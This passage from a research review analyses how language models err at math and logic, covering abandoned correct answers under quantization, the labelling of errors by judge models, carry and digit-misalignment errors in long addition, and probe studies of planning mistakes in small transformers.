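A reasoning model can catch its own miscalculations without an interpreter, because reinforcement learning has trained it to write long chains of thought in which it checks and revises its work. In the pencil problem, such a model might write 14 × 12 = 148, recalculate the product as 140 + 28, and correct it to 168. It might then reach the right answer, 7, but go on to write that each teacher may keep 28 pencils, and give a different answer several pages later.

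The older error classes fit such a solution badly, because they assume a single line of working in which a fault leads to the wrong answer. A researcher who labels the first wrong step would record a calculation error here, although the miscalculation did no harm and the doubt about the teachers led to the wrong answer. Under the repair criterion, the smallest repair is to delete everything after the 7, and none of the four classes that Wei and colleagues used describes that.

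### An early count with no calculation errors

*Scheherazade*, which tested o1-preview, GPT-4o and two other models in 2024, was one of the first hand counts to include a reasoning model. It joins GSM8K problems with conditions. For example, Janet's ducks lay 20 eggs a day if James runs 490 meters a week and 16 if he doesn't, so the solver has to work out James's distance before starting on the eggs. In the harder version, each condition appears before the problem whose answer determines whether it is true. With ten problems joined in this version, GPT-4o solved 5.5% and o1-preview 92.5%.

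Its finding of no calculation errors is based on only 40 wrong answers from each of these two models. By Wilson's method, the true share for each model could still be as high as about 9%. The paper's explanation is that language models can now run computations, but the small numbers in GSM8K problems would explain the result equally well. In tests by Shrestha and colleagues, even GPT-3.5 Turbo seldom miscalculated when the numbers were short.

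Calculation errors still occurred, even on these problems. Outside the sample, GPT-4o sometimes got a calculation wrong and repeated it until it reached its output limit, after about 100,000 characters.

Later studies of other problems found many more, both in o1-mini's failures and on the engineering problems in *EngTrace*. For models that reason at length, the share also depends on how researchers treat cases where the model finds a correct answer and then abandons it.

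### Right answers that a model gives up

Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) classified this failure separately, as overthinking, in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*. They were studying quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's parameters with fewer bits. The rounding slightly changes the probability of each possible next token.

They classified the errors of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The model attempted 500 MATH problems at full precision and after each of three kinds of quantization (GPTQ, FlatQuant and AWQ). GPT-5 then put every wrong answer in one of four classes. The classes were overthinking, logical errors (a wrong plan or an early misunderstanding), arithmetic errors in an otherwise correct approach, and other errors, such as badly formatted answers and invented conditions. The last column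 of the table combines all the classes except overthinking.

| Version | Wrong answers | Overthinking | Share | All other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 72 | 19 | 26% | 53 |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 142 | 39 | 27% | 103 |
| FlatQuant, 4 bits | 168 | 64 | 38% | 104 |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 265 | 139 | 52% | 126 |

Lotfi and colleagues emphasize that overthinking errors rose from 19 to 139. With GPTQ, however, overthinking's share of all errors hardly changed, because the other errors nearly doubled as well. Quantization can therefore increase errors overall without making a model especially prone to abandoning right answers.

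One of the problems asks for the largest eight-digit number in base 2, written in base 10. The full-precision model answered 255 after about 1,100 tokens. The AWQ version also reached 255, but its reasoning then turned to whether "eight-digit" might refer to base 10, and it never gave a final answer. It made no mathematical error that a calculator or interpreter could have corrected.

To test whether hesitation was causing such failures, the researchers lowered the probability of 50 words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe" while the model was writing. For the AWQ version, overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58 and total errors fell from 265 to 194. Other errors rose only from 126 to 136, so most of the abandoned answers became correct. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty based on accuracy on the same problems, which probably makes the improvement look slightly larger than it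 is. Lowering the probability of 50 random words gave no such benefit.

They also compared the probabilities that the AWQ and full-precision versions gave to each next token. These differed most at words like "wait" and least at digits and mathematical symbols, which suggests that rounding affects decisions about what to do next more than it affects arithmetic. But many digits in a solution repeat earlier ones and are easy to predict, so close agreement on digits is only weak evidence that rounding left the arithmetic intact.

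The instructions to GPT-5 also affect the counts because they required it to choose overthinking whenever the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning but was not the final answer. Suppose the model finds the correct answer, 7 pencils, then miscalculates 14 × 12 while checking its work and changes its answer. The label is overthinking, even though a calculation error caused the wrong answer. The arithmetic class contains only miscalculations in solutions that never reached the correct answer, so it understates how often arithmetic errors caused wrong answers.

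### What goes wrong after the right answer

The overthinking label shows that a model abandoned a correct answer, but not why. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of 4,842 such failures. They cut each finished chain of thought at every line break, added the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem," and made the model answer immediately. They call a failure harmful overthinking if the model answered correctly at any cut but its final answer was wrong. A model judge, Qwen3.6-35B, then compared the text up to the last correct cut with the complete text and identified the main error after that cut.

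This analysis classifies errors as calculation, logical or visual. It includes a visual class because the five models read images as well as text, and the problems include diagrams and pictures. In one visual error, a model correctly counted six bricks, then wrote that two were missing on the right and changed its answer to five.

Calculation errors were the smallest class for every model on all six problem sets, with shares from 0% to 20.6%. They were between 11% and 21% on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, but below 2% on AI2D, whose questions about science diagrams require little calculation.

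Even these figures overstate what a calculator could fix, because the calculation-error class includes choosing a wrong formula. In the printed example of a calculation error, the model had the correct angle, 65°, but then wrote 2x = 180° − 157° = 23° and concluded that x = 61°. Half of 23 is 11.5, so a calculator would still have given a wrong answer.

The sample contains only chains of thought from which the model could already give the right answer, so it excludes any miscalculation that kept the model from ever reaching that answer. The percentages show how these models lose correct answers. They are not shares of all failures, so they are not directly comparable with the 8% for LaMDA or the 35% for Minerva. Caldarella and colleagues do not report checking the judge's labels by hand.

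Some of the "correct answers" may have been lucky guesses. A model that has to answer a multiple-choice question at 20 different points has a good chance of being right once without solving it. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should make harmful overthinking more common on multiple-choice questions, but they found it in 11% of those and 24% of questions with free answers. This argument is reasonable, although free-answer questions may also be harder and lead to longer chains, with more points at which the model has to answer.

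Text-only models had the same problem on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is unlikely. Qwen3 solved 58.3% of the 2025 problems, but could give the right answer at some point in its reasoning on 91.7% of them. Its reasoning chains averaged 372 lines, which gave it many chances to reach the right answer. Caldarella and colleagues did not classify the text-only models' errors, so the role of calculation in those failures remains open.

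Shortening the reasoning does not reliably reduce errors. When the researchers stopped the image-reading models once their answer had stayed the same for five lines, the average chain shrank from 17.2 lines to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% and harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4% of problems. Discouraging hesitation helped the damaged model that Lotfi and colleagues tested, but a rule that stops at any stable answer will also stop at wrong answers that the model would have corrected.

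### One label for each AIME failure

If a classification scheme has no overthinking class, an abandoned answer has to be classified by whatever error led the model away from it. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, used such a scheme on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The model attempted the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 five times each, in nine languages besides English. In one setting, it read the problem in the other language but reasoned in English. In the second, it read and reasoned in the other language.

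The researchers sampled 100 wrong responses per language and setting, excluding those in which the model switched to the wrong language. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave each response one of five labels, identifying the mistake that contributed most to the wrong answer. The table gives the averages. The last row is what remains after subtracting the other three.

| Label | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the problem's language |
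|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: an invalid step or a faulty plan | 47.6% | 34.4% |
| Conceptual: a missing or misused fact or theorem | 21.4% | 24.9% |
| Output: wrong format or endless repetition | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| Misreading and calculation together | 30.3% | 29.4% |

Calculation errors therefore made up less than a third of the failures in both settings. The true figure is probably well below that, since misreadings alone accounted for about 34% of the failures in Latvian. Barua and colleagues report that this share barely depended on the language of the reasoning, which is plausible because equations look much the same in French and English solutions.

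Reasoning errors fell from 47.6% to 34.4% of failures when the model had to reason in the other language, mostly because it failed far more often overall. Multiplying these shares by the failure rates gives roughly 21 to 23 reasoning errors per 100 responses in both settings. The added failures included endless repetition and conceptual errors.

The labelling rules probably lowered the share of errors labelled as calculation errors. The judge could choose that label only if every earlier step was correct, and a chain of 10,000 tokens nearly always contains an earlier mistake. The judge's instructions also didn't include a reference answer.

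Native speakers reviewed 20 labels in each of four languages and found high agreement, but the paper gives no figure for it. The samples are also not fully independent, because 100 failures on 60 problems must include repeated failures on the same problem. The sample for Japanese reasoning cannot have contained 100 failures, because only about a quarter of the 300 responses stayed in Japanese, and about 58 of those were wrong.

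### Has the share of calculation errors fallen?

None of these studies applies the same classes to an older model, so their percentages cannot show a trend. The data of Sun and colleagues come closer to showing one, because every model attempted the same problems and one judge labelled all the failures. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-mini, miscalculation labels fell by 82%, from about 17,700 to 3,200, while all other labels together fell by 57%. The different mix of failed problems cannot explain the drop in numbers, since both models started from the same set. On problems like those in GSM8K and MATH, calculation errors have probably declined faster than other errors.

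Calculation slips were still the most common errors for three of the four models in *EngTrace*, where people labeled the errors and the problems need long numerical work. Their share has fallen where the arithmetic was already easy, but it can remain high where the numbers are awkward.

The evidence for the decline also depends heavily on individual judge models. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o, Lotfi and colleagues GPT-5, Caldarella and colleagues Qwen3.6-35B, and Barua and colleagues Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only Lotfi and colleagues report how often their judge agreed with people on the classes themselves, which was over 95% of the time on a subset of errors. They had revised the judge's instructions until it reached that level, so agreement on new errors may be lower.

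These judges could overstate or understate the share of miscalculations. Earlier judges labelled far too many errors as miscalculations when choosing from a fixed list, and if the newer ones do the same, the true shares are even lower than reported. The rules on overthinking and on earlier missteps have the opposite effect, lowering the reported shares. Having a second judge from another developer label the same failures would show, with little effort, how much the shares depend on the judge.

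### When a list of cases is incomplete

One kind of error still common in the strongest models is hard to classify as either a calculation slip or a reasoning error. In *HyperLogic*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 922 questions about 195 long logic puzzles in Chinese. Many questions ask for every possible case or for the number of cases. Two AI agents independently translated each puzzle into logic, a human expert reviewed their work, and formal solvers then produced the reference answers.

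DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sorted the wrong answers into nine classes. Answers that left out valid cases or included invalid ones made up 50% to 64% of every model's errors. Misread rules were the next most common, at 12% to 26%. Six of the models missed valid cases 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they added invalid ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol did both about equally.

These shares partly reflect the design of the test. The authoring agents made the puzzles harder by adding branches and rewriting simple questions to ask for sets and exact counts, so the test produces many incomplete lists. The label also describes the error in the answer, not its cause.

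An invented example shows the difficulty. A club with four members, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev, needs a committee of two, but Ana and Ben refuse to serve together. Five pairs are possible, but a model lists only four, omitting the pair Cleo and Dev. It may have applied the rule correctly but missed a pair, or it may have wrongly inferred that either Ana or Ben has to serve, which gives the same four pairs.

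In the first case, the model specified the right set but worked out its members incorrectly. That fits the definition of a calculation error, and a program testing all six pairs against the rule would correct it. In the second case, the program would contain the false rule and return the same four pairs, so the error lies in the reasoning. A fair test would be to have a program list the cases using the rules as the model stated them, and see whether the list is now complete. Yang et al. and Shrestha et al. used the same idea to separate calculation errors from faulty formulas.

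*HyperLogic* does not include this test for the 195 puzzles, but it does compare error rates on questions with large and small answers. If models were mainly losing track, they should make more errors as the lists get longer. GLM-5.3's error rate was 2.3 times as high on questions with large answers as on those with small ones, three other models showed smaller increases, and DeepSeek V4 Pro showed almost none. The two best models did better on the large answers, where GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was half as high. The two sets of questions may differ in other ways, but for these two models length alone does not seem to be the obstacle.

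The models also differed in how the length of their reasoning related to correctness. On the hardest third of the puzzles, Claude Opus 5 wrote a median of 73,400 tokens when it was right and 9,500 when it was wrong, which suggests it often stopped before it had examined every case. GLM-5.3 wrote slightly more when it was wrong. Across the whole set, it reached its limit of 131,000 tokens without giving a usable answer in 99 of 585 attempts.

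The other result comes from a separate set of 100 puzzles with far more combinations to consider. No model solved more than 16% of these by reasoning alone. When the models could write and run code, their scores rose by 17 to 40 points. Most wrote ordinary Python programs, which typically tried candidate solutions and discarded those that broke a rule. Much of the difficulty was therefore work that a program can do, and to that extent the failures resemble calculation errors.

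The best model with code solved only 55.7%. Some of the remaining failures may have been searches too large for the three-hour limit, but others began with a badly translated rule. When the researchers also offered the models the logic library that had produced the reference answers, five models scored higher and two scored lower. On puzzles where DeepSeek V4 Pro used the library and gave an answer both with and without it, accuracy fell from 59.3% without the library to 42.6% with it. The library's solvers search at least as well as a hand-written loop, so the most likely cause is that the model made more mistakes when translating the puzzles into the library's terms.

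## How frontier models fail at long addition

Most of the studies above treat calculation errors as a single class. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) divides that class further for one operation, the addition of two whole numbers. Adding two given numbers requires almost no interpretation or planning, so nearly every wrong answer is a calculation error. The leading models of 2025 made most of their errors by misaligning a number or mishandling a carry.

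### Ten thousand sums per model

For every length from 1 to 100 digits, Bie and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of numbers of that length. They sent each addition problem to seven systems: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code execution, and Gemma 3 27B. The prompt gave the problem and added "Write just the answer", so the replies contained no written steps. They do not report how much hidden reasoning the models did first. They tried other prompts, but none clearly raised accuracy.

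The grading was lenient. If a reply contained several numbers and one of them was the correct sum, it counted as correct.

The paper plots accuracy by length but doesn't list the values. Without code execution, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Some models did better on certain longer sums than on shorter ones. Across all seven systems, the two main faults alone account for 17,971 wrong answers out of 70,000, or just over a quarter. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution made few errors, and these occurred when it ran no code or miscopied the result.

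*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) tested addition with reasoning switched on and fitted a curve to each model's accuracy. The curve for Gemini 2.5 Flash gives an accuracy of about 90% at 10 digits and 50% at 20. Reasoning before answering is therefore not enough to prevent these errors.

### Misalignment and close carries

In a misalignment error, the model adds the right digits in the wrong columns. In this invented example, the second number has moved one place to the right:

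```
Correct        Misaligned

  482915         482915
+ 137264       +  137264
--------       ---------
  620179         4966414
```

Bie and colleagues count a wrong answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits match the sum that results from shifting one number by up to ten places. They check only the beginning because models often make further mistakes later in a misaligned answer. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

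A close carry error involves a column that adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry from the column to its right. The smallest total that carries 1 to the left is 10, so a total of 9 falls just short.

| Sum | Tens column | Correct answer | Close carry error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 255 | 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so carry 1 | 402 | 302 |
| 147 + 251 | 4 + 5 = 9, so carry nothing | 398 | 498 |

The researchers identify these errors by the leftmost wrong digit, which must be one too small next to a column that totals 10, or one too large next to a column that totals 9. If the wrong digit were random, only about 2% of the models' errors would fit this description.

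The next table gives the share of each model's errors that fall into either class, how many digits the model reads as one token, and how far its misaligned numbers usually shift.

| Model | Errors explained | Digits per token | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Up to 3 | Either direction |
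| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly close carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 made mostly misalignment errors. Two models with the same number of calculation errors can thus have different weaknesses. Some of the remaining errors are runaway answers, which are at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes have thousands of digits.

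### How tokens may cause misalignment

GPT-5 is more accurate when the length of the numbers is a multiple of three, especially for long numbers. Its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, cuts a number into groups of three digits from the left and puts any remaining digits in a shorter group at the end. It splits 123456789 into 123, 456 and 789, but 12345678 into 123, 456 and 78, so the token 456 stands for 456 thousands in the first number and 456 hundreds in the second. To work out the value of an early token, the network has to take the length of the whole number into account, and a mistake there would put digits in the wrong columns.

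The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also vary with a period of three, unlike those of the Gemini and Gemma models, which tokenize each digit separately. The size of the shift also fits this pattern, since the most common shift is exactly one token for every model except GPT-5.

This evidence is correlational, but an earlier experiment changed the grouping directly. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) put commas in the numbers so that the groups of three digits started from the right. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then added much more accurately. Larger models gained less from the change, perhaps because they are better at adding numbers grouped from the left.

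But uneven groups cannot be the whole explanation, because Bie and colleagues found more misalignment overall in the models that read one digit at a time, and those models have no uneven groups. A 60-digit number is 60 tokens for these models and 20 for GPT-5, so they may have more chances to misidentify a digit's position in a long row of similar tokens.

Raju and Netrapalli similarly argue that small errors build up over a long input in attention, the mechanism a network uses to select the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. They tested a remedy on multiplication by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write each number as a polynomial, which labels every digit with its place. With this prompt, Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The labels probably helped the network find the right digits, although the prompt also changed the method of multiplying.

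### Independent carry errors

Close carry errors follow a simpler pattern. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, and makes no other errors, it gets a sum with *n* close carries right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

About 19% of the columns in a random sum add up to 9 or 10, so a sum of roughly 100 digits has about 20 close carries. If *p*, the chance of getting a close carry wrong, is 0.01, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The model will therefore get nearly one in five of these sums wrong. If *p* is 0.05, it will solve only about 36% of them.

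Bie and colleagues tested the assumption that errors are independent on sums with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. They left out answers with other kinds of error and chose *p* for each model to match its error rate. They counted how many close carries each model got right before its first mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance of exactly *i* successes before the first mistake is *p*(1 − *p*)^*i*. The counts were close to this formula for several models, and closest for Gemma 3 27B. Some models were less likely to fail at the last close carry, where few digits remain to the right.

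Two other studies seem to contradict this result. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on addition and two other repetitive tasks, with tools switched off. For all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy stayed high for short inputs and then fell faster than the exponential decline that a constant, independent error rate per step would produce. Raju and Netrapalli also found that the exponential formula fits poorly.

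Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different steps influence one another, but their curves could also arise if the error rate were the same at every step of a given sum and higher in longer sums. If this rate, *p*, were 0.001 in a 20-digit sum with four close carries and 0.01 in a 100-digit sum with 20, accuracy would fall from 99.6% to 82%. If *p* were 0.01 in both, accuracy on the shorter sum would be 96%. Bie and colleagues held the number of close carries fixed, so their result is compatible with a rate that rises with length. The formula (1 − *p*)^*n* therefore reasonably describes accuracy on sums of one length, but a *p* measured on short sums will probably overestimate accuracy on long ones.

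### What happens to a carry inside the network

A model writes the leftmost digit of a sum first, so it has to predict any carry from the columns to the right. People add from right to left, which gives them each carry before they need it.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that some small models look only one column ahead when adding. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity, on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. While the models were writing the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum, the probes could often identify the coming tens digit but seldom the units digit.

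The tens digits are usually enough to tell whether there is a carry into the hundreds column. In 147 + 293, they add up to 13, so there must be a carry. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so there is a carry only if the units digits add up to 10 or more. Both models often got the hundreds digit wrong when the tens digits added up to 9, but were accurate when they added up to anything else.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model that looks one column ahead and guesses in the unclear cases would get 97.4% of first digits right, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they observed. But they treat all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely, when 9, the most common, occurs in 10% of cases. Correcting this lowers the prediction to about 95%. Gemma scored 97% to 98%, so it must sometimes use information from columns further right.

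In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for both kinds of close carry. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it added three ten-digit numbers, and they propose that the network estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. For the hundreds column of 147 + 255, this quantity is 9/10 from the tens plus 12/100 from the units, or 1.02, which rounds down to a carry of 1. For 147 + 251 it is 0.98, which rounds down to 0. A small error in the estimate can change either carry.

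Every close carry, as Bie and colleagues define it, lies within 0.1 of this threshold. In Qwen3-4B, errors were most frequent near whole numbers, and the pattern fitted an estimate with random noise that has a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, a network would lose the carry in 147 + 255 about a third of the time, but would almost never lose the one in 147 + 293, where the quantity is 1.40.

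Wen and colleagues also tested whether the carry was the weak point. When they combined the column total that a probe read from the network with the true carry, 96.0% of the digits were right. When they combined the true column total with the carry read from the network, 90.5% were right. They also shifted the network's activity toward a larger carry, and its predicted digit went up by one. A smaller shift was enough when the carry was close to the threshold.

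The two explanations predict different results for a sum such as 162 + 243. The tens digits add up to exactly 10, so a model that looks one column ahead will always carry correctly. Under the noise explanation, the quantity is 1.05, and errors should be fairly common at that value. Bie and colleagues count both 162 + 243 and 147 + 255 as close carries. Counting them separately would show which explanation fits the frontier models better.

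Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models represent numbers along a helix and use the helix to add. According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for physics and AI, the researchers confirmed each step causally. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. If each column has its own neurons, information about a carry has to pass between groups and may become unreliable there. None of this interpretability work examined a frontier model adding 50-digit numbers, and it explains close carries much better than misalignment.

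### Slips or limits?

A model that gets 14 close carries right and the fifteenth wrong can evidently handle close carries, so the error looks like a slip. However, Bie and colleagues report only one answer per sum, which is too few to confirm this. The "noise" that Wen and colleagues describe varies between sums, but a network given exactly the same prompt will produce essentially the same internal estimate each time. A model could therefore make the same close carry error on every attempt, and majority voting would help only if the attempts differed in their reasoning or wording.

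Prompting the models to use a different method is a better test of what they can do. Raju and Netrapalli wrote a prompt that made them list the digits of both numbers, reverse the lists, add the digits in pairs and then carry from right to left. With this prompt, fitted accuracy on 20-digit sums rose from about 50% to 79% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from about 45% to 95% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 was therefore able to compute most of the 20-digit sums it had been getting wrong when it was told exactly how to proceed.

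Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary sums varied so erratically with length that no smooth curve fitted it. When the model was told which method to use, its accuracy followed the same kind of curve as the other models'. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that without this instruction it uses different methods for different lengths, which might also explain the uneven results in *AI-rithmetic*.

Even with the prescribed method, accuracy eventually fell as the numbers grew. The same happened when the researchers supplied a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. These errors are slips in that the model gets nearly every step right, but over enough steps they put a practical limit on what it can solve. The one-column lookahead of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B is closer to a true limit when they answer without written steps, because the network barely contains the missing information when it writes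 the digit.

### What this means for GSM8K

Sums in GSM8K are far shorter. Sums of two two-digit numbers average about 0.4 close carries, so a model with *p* at 0.01 would get about one in 250 wrong, and *p* is probably lower for short numbers. The test for misalignment requires six matching digits, so it doesn't work on sums this short. GSM-Hard, with numbers of up to seven digits, is closer to the conditions of *AI-rithmetic*.

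GSM8K also requires multiplication and division, where models can make other errors. When LaMDA gave 3 × 25 × 8 as 300 instead of 600, it made neither a misalignment nor a close carry error. The percentages in *AI-rithmetic* therefore don't tell us how the calculation errors in the GSM8K studies divide into types. *AI-rithmetic* does show that a model can score very highly on GSM8K and still add long numbers unreliably.

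### Tests of newer models

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on 44 combinations of number task and format. The table compares their accuracy on numbers of ordinary length and on longer numbers.

| Model | Ordinary length | Longer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
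| Gemini 3, extended reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Length remained a problem for these models, but extended reasoning removed most of it for Gemini 3, using about 6,000 extra tokens per problem. The averages include tasks such as comparing decimals and converting fractions, so they do not show how much of the gain was in addition.

In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every multiplication right, including a problem with two nine-digit numbers that no model had solved in May 2025. Multiplying nine-digit numbers involves many additions and carries, so these models must handle short carries very reliably or check their work. The test does not include numbers of 20 to 100 digits, the lengths at which the models in *AI-rithmetic* failed most often.

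## Planning errors that can be read inside the network

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks from scratch on word problems whose arithmetic is so easy that nearly every error is in choosing what to compute. They then looked for the causes of errors in the networks' internal states as well as in their written solutions.

### Problems built from a graph

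A program generates the problem set, called iGSM, which imitates the structure of GSM8K. It first creates a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. It then writes a sentence for each stated quantity, shuffles the sentences, and adds a question asking for one of the quantities. Because the graph is known, a second program can check every step of a solution as well as the answer.

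*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example problem about how many organs a salt marsh has. The content is absurd, so common sense neither helps nor misleads.

| Quantity | Definition | Needed for the answer | Ready at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ileums per manatee | 18 | Yes | Yes |
| Walruses per estuary | 2 | No | Yes |
| Manatees per salt marsh | 3 more than ileums per manatee | Yes | No |
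| Salivary glands per manatee | Same as manatees per salt marsh | Yes | No |
| Organs per manatee | Ileums plus salivary glands | Yes | No |
| Organs per salt marsh | Manatees times organs per manatee | Yes | No |

The problem never states the last two definitions, so the solver has to infer them. A correct solution computes each of the five needed quantities after its inputs. A model that computes organs per manatee before salivary glands has skipped a step. Computing the walruses is unnecessary but harmless.

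All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16 and no value exceeds 22. The solutions also break long calculations into steps that each use two numbers. Ye and colleagues made the arithmetic this easy so that it would not cause failures.

Their main network has the 12-layer design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with about 124 million parameters. They trained one version on problems with up to 15 operations and another on problems with up to 21, always with the shortest solution. The test problems used solution patterns absent from the training data. Accuracy was about 99% at the longest trained lengths, but fell to about 78% at 23 operations for the first version and 84% at 32 operations for the second. In their correct solutions, the networks almost never computed an unnecessary quantity.

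### How a probe reads the two facts

At each layer, a network represents every token as a list of numbers called its hidden state. Ye and colleagues kept the network fixed and trained probes on these numbers, as the addition studies did to look for carries. If a probe predicts a fact correctly on new problems, the hidden state contains that fact in an easily readable form.

To probe for a particular quantity, Ye and colleagues cut the text off at a chosen point, added the quantity's name, and read the last layer's state at the end of the name. Their probe could slightly adjust how the network represented its input, so it might have learned some of the task by itself. As a check, they trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, and that probe did much worse.

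The two facts that matter most here are whether a quantity is needed for the answer and whether it is ready, meaning that the solution has already computed all its inputs. The probe for "needed" read the network after the question and before the first written step. On the medium problems, with the question at the end, this probe was 99.8% accurate at 15 operations and 94.7% at 23. The probe for "ready" was about 99% accurate at every length from 20 to 23.

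A third probe predicted whether a quantity was both needed and ready, again with about 99% accuracy, though always answering "no" would be right 92% of the time. In problems with 23 operations, the probe identified 93.4% of the quantities that were both needed and ready.

Another probe predicted which quantities depend on which with about 99% accuracy, even before the question appeared, so the networks had usually encoded the sentences correctly. Their errors look more like bad planning than misreading, although Ye and colleagues do not report this probe's accuracy on the failed problems alone.

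### False readings before needless and premature steps

Needless steps were too rare to study on ordinary test problems, so the researchers kept each problem but asked about a different quantity. This produced up to 0.44 needless quantities per correct solution. In wrong solutions to ordinary problems, the first wrong quantity was not ready to be computed in all but a handful of the cases they counted.

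The table combines the published counts for problems that end with the question. A false reading here means the probe output "yes" when the correct answer was "no". The last column gives the probe's error rate over all quantities.

| Quantity in the solution | Fact | Problems | False readings | Usual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless | Needed | Medium | 60% of 2,180 | 4–7% |
| Needless | Needed | Hard | 79% of 8,431 | 8–10% |
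| First wrong | Ready | Medium | 28% of 1,725 | 1% |
| First wrong | Ready | Hard | 39% of 2,110 | 1% |
| First wrong | Needed and ready | Medium | 55% of 1,730 | 1% |
| First wrong | Needed and ready | Hard | 55% of 2,112 | 1–2% |

The clearest result is for needless steps. Before a network wrote anything, its state had already marked as needed most of the quantities that it later computed needlessly, so the probe could have been used to predict many of these steps.

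Puduppully and colleagues suggest where such false states come from. They retrained similar networks and found that, after the question was changed, the needless steps included computations left over from the original question. The program that writes iGSM problems chooses the needed quantities first and adds the others around them, so the sentences may still contain clues to the original question. If so, the false state comes from a habit learned in training that fails when the question changes, and short solutions are weaker evidence of planning than Ye and colleagues assume. Networks trained on valid solutions with extra steps also wrote extra steps.

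The evidence is more mixed for wrong solutions. Ye and colleagues conclude that the errors mainly come from states that falsely mark a quantity as ready, or as needed and ready. But the reading for "needed and ready" was false in only 55% of cases, and the reading for "ready" alone was correct in most cases. A companion paper from the same group, *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), emphasizes the correct readings. It reports that about 60% of the time, the network's state shows the mistake as soon as the network writes the wrong quantity's name.

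The two accounts are compatible if writing a quantity's name changes the network's state. The network has to choose among all the quantities before it writes the name, but can then focus on the inputs of the one it named. The probe works by appending the name, so it reads something close to the later state and may understate how often the state was wrong when the network made its choice.

### Systematic errors and second attempts

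The networks always chose the most likely next token in these tests, so none of the errors came from random sampling. This is part of what Ye and colleagues mean when they call many of the errors systematic. But a network might not fail at the same step in a slightly different problem, so some of these errors could still be slips.

In a more direct test in the companion paper, a program deleted the latest sentence whenever the probe for "ready" signalled an error, then had the network sample another, up to ten times per solution. This raised accuracy on problems with 23 operations only from 78% to 80%. A detector that used the true graph raised it much more, so a second attempt often produced a good step. The probe limited the gain because it missed errors that were not reflected in the network's internal state and sometimes flagged correct steps.

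Training the network on solutions that contained errors worked far better. Ye and colleagues inserted wrong quantities into the training solutions and immediately followed each one with a marker meaning "go back". With the most errors inserted, accuracy on problems requiring 23 operations rose from 78% to about 95%, with no increase in the amount of training text. Adjusting a small number of parameters in an already trained network did not have this effect.

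When a model computes a quantity too early, the written solution seems to have a missing-step error, the type Wei and colleagues found in 22% of LaMDA's failures. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether the model usually includes such a step and left it out this time, or whether its internal state wrongly marked the next quantity as ready to compute. Majority voting corrects only slips, so it should help in the first case, but not in the second if most attempts start from the same wrong state.

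### Depth matters more than width

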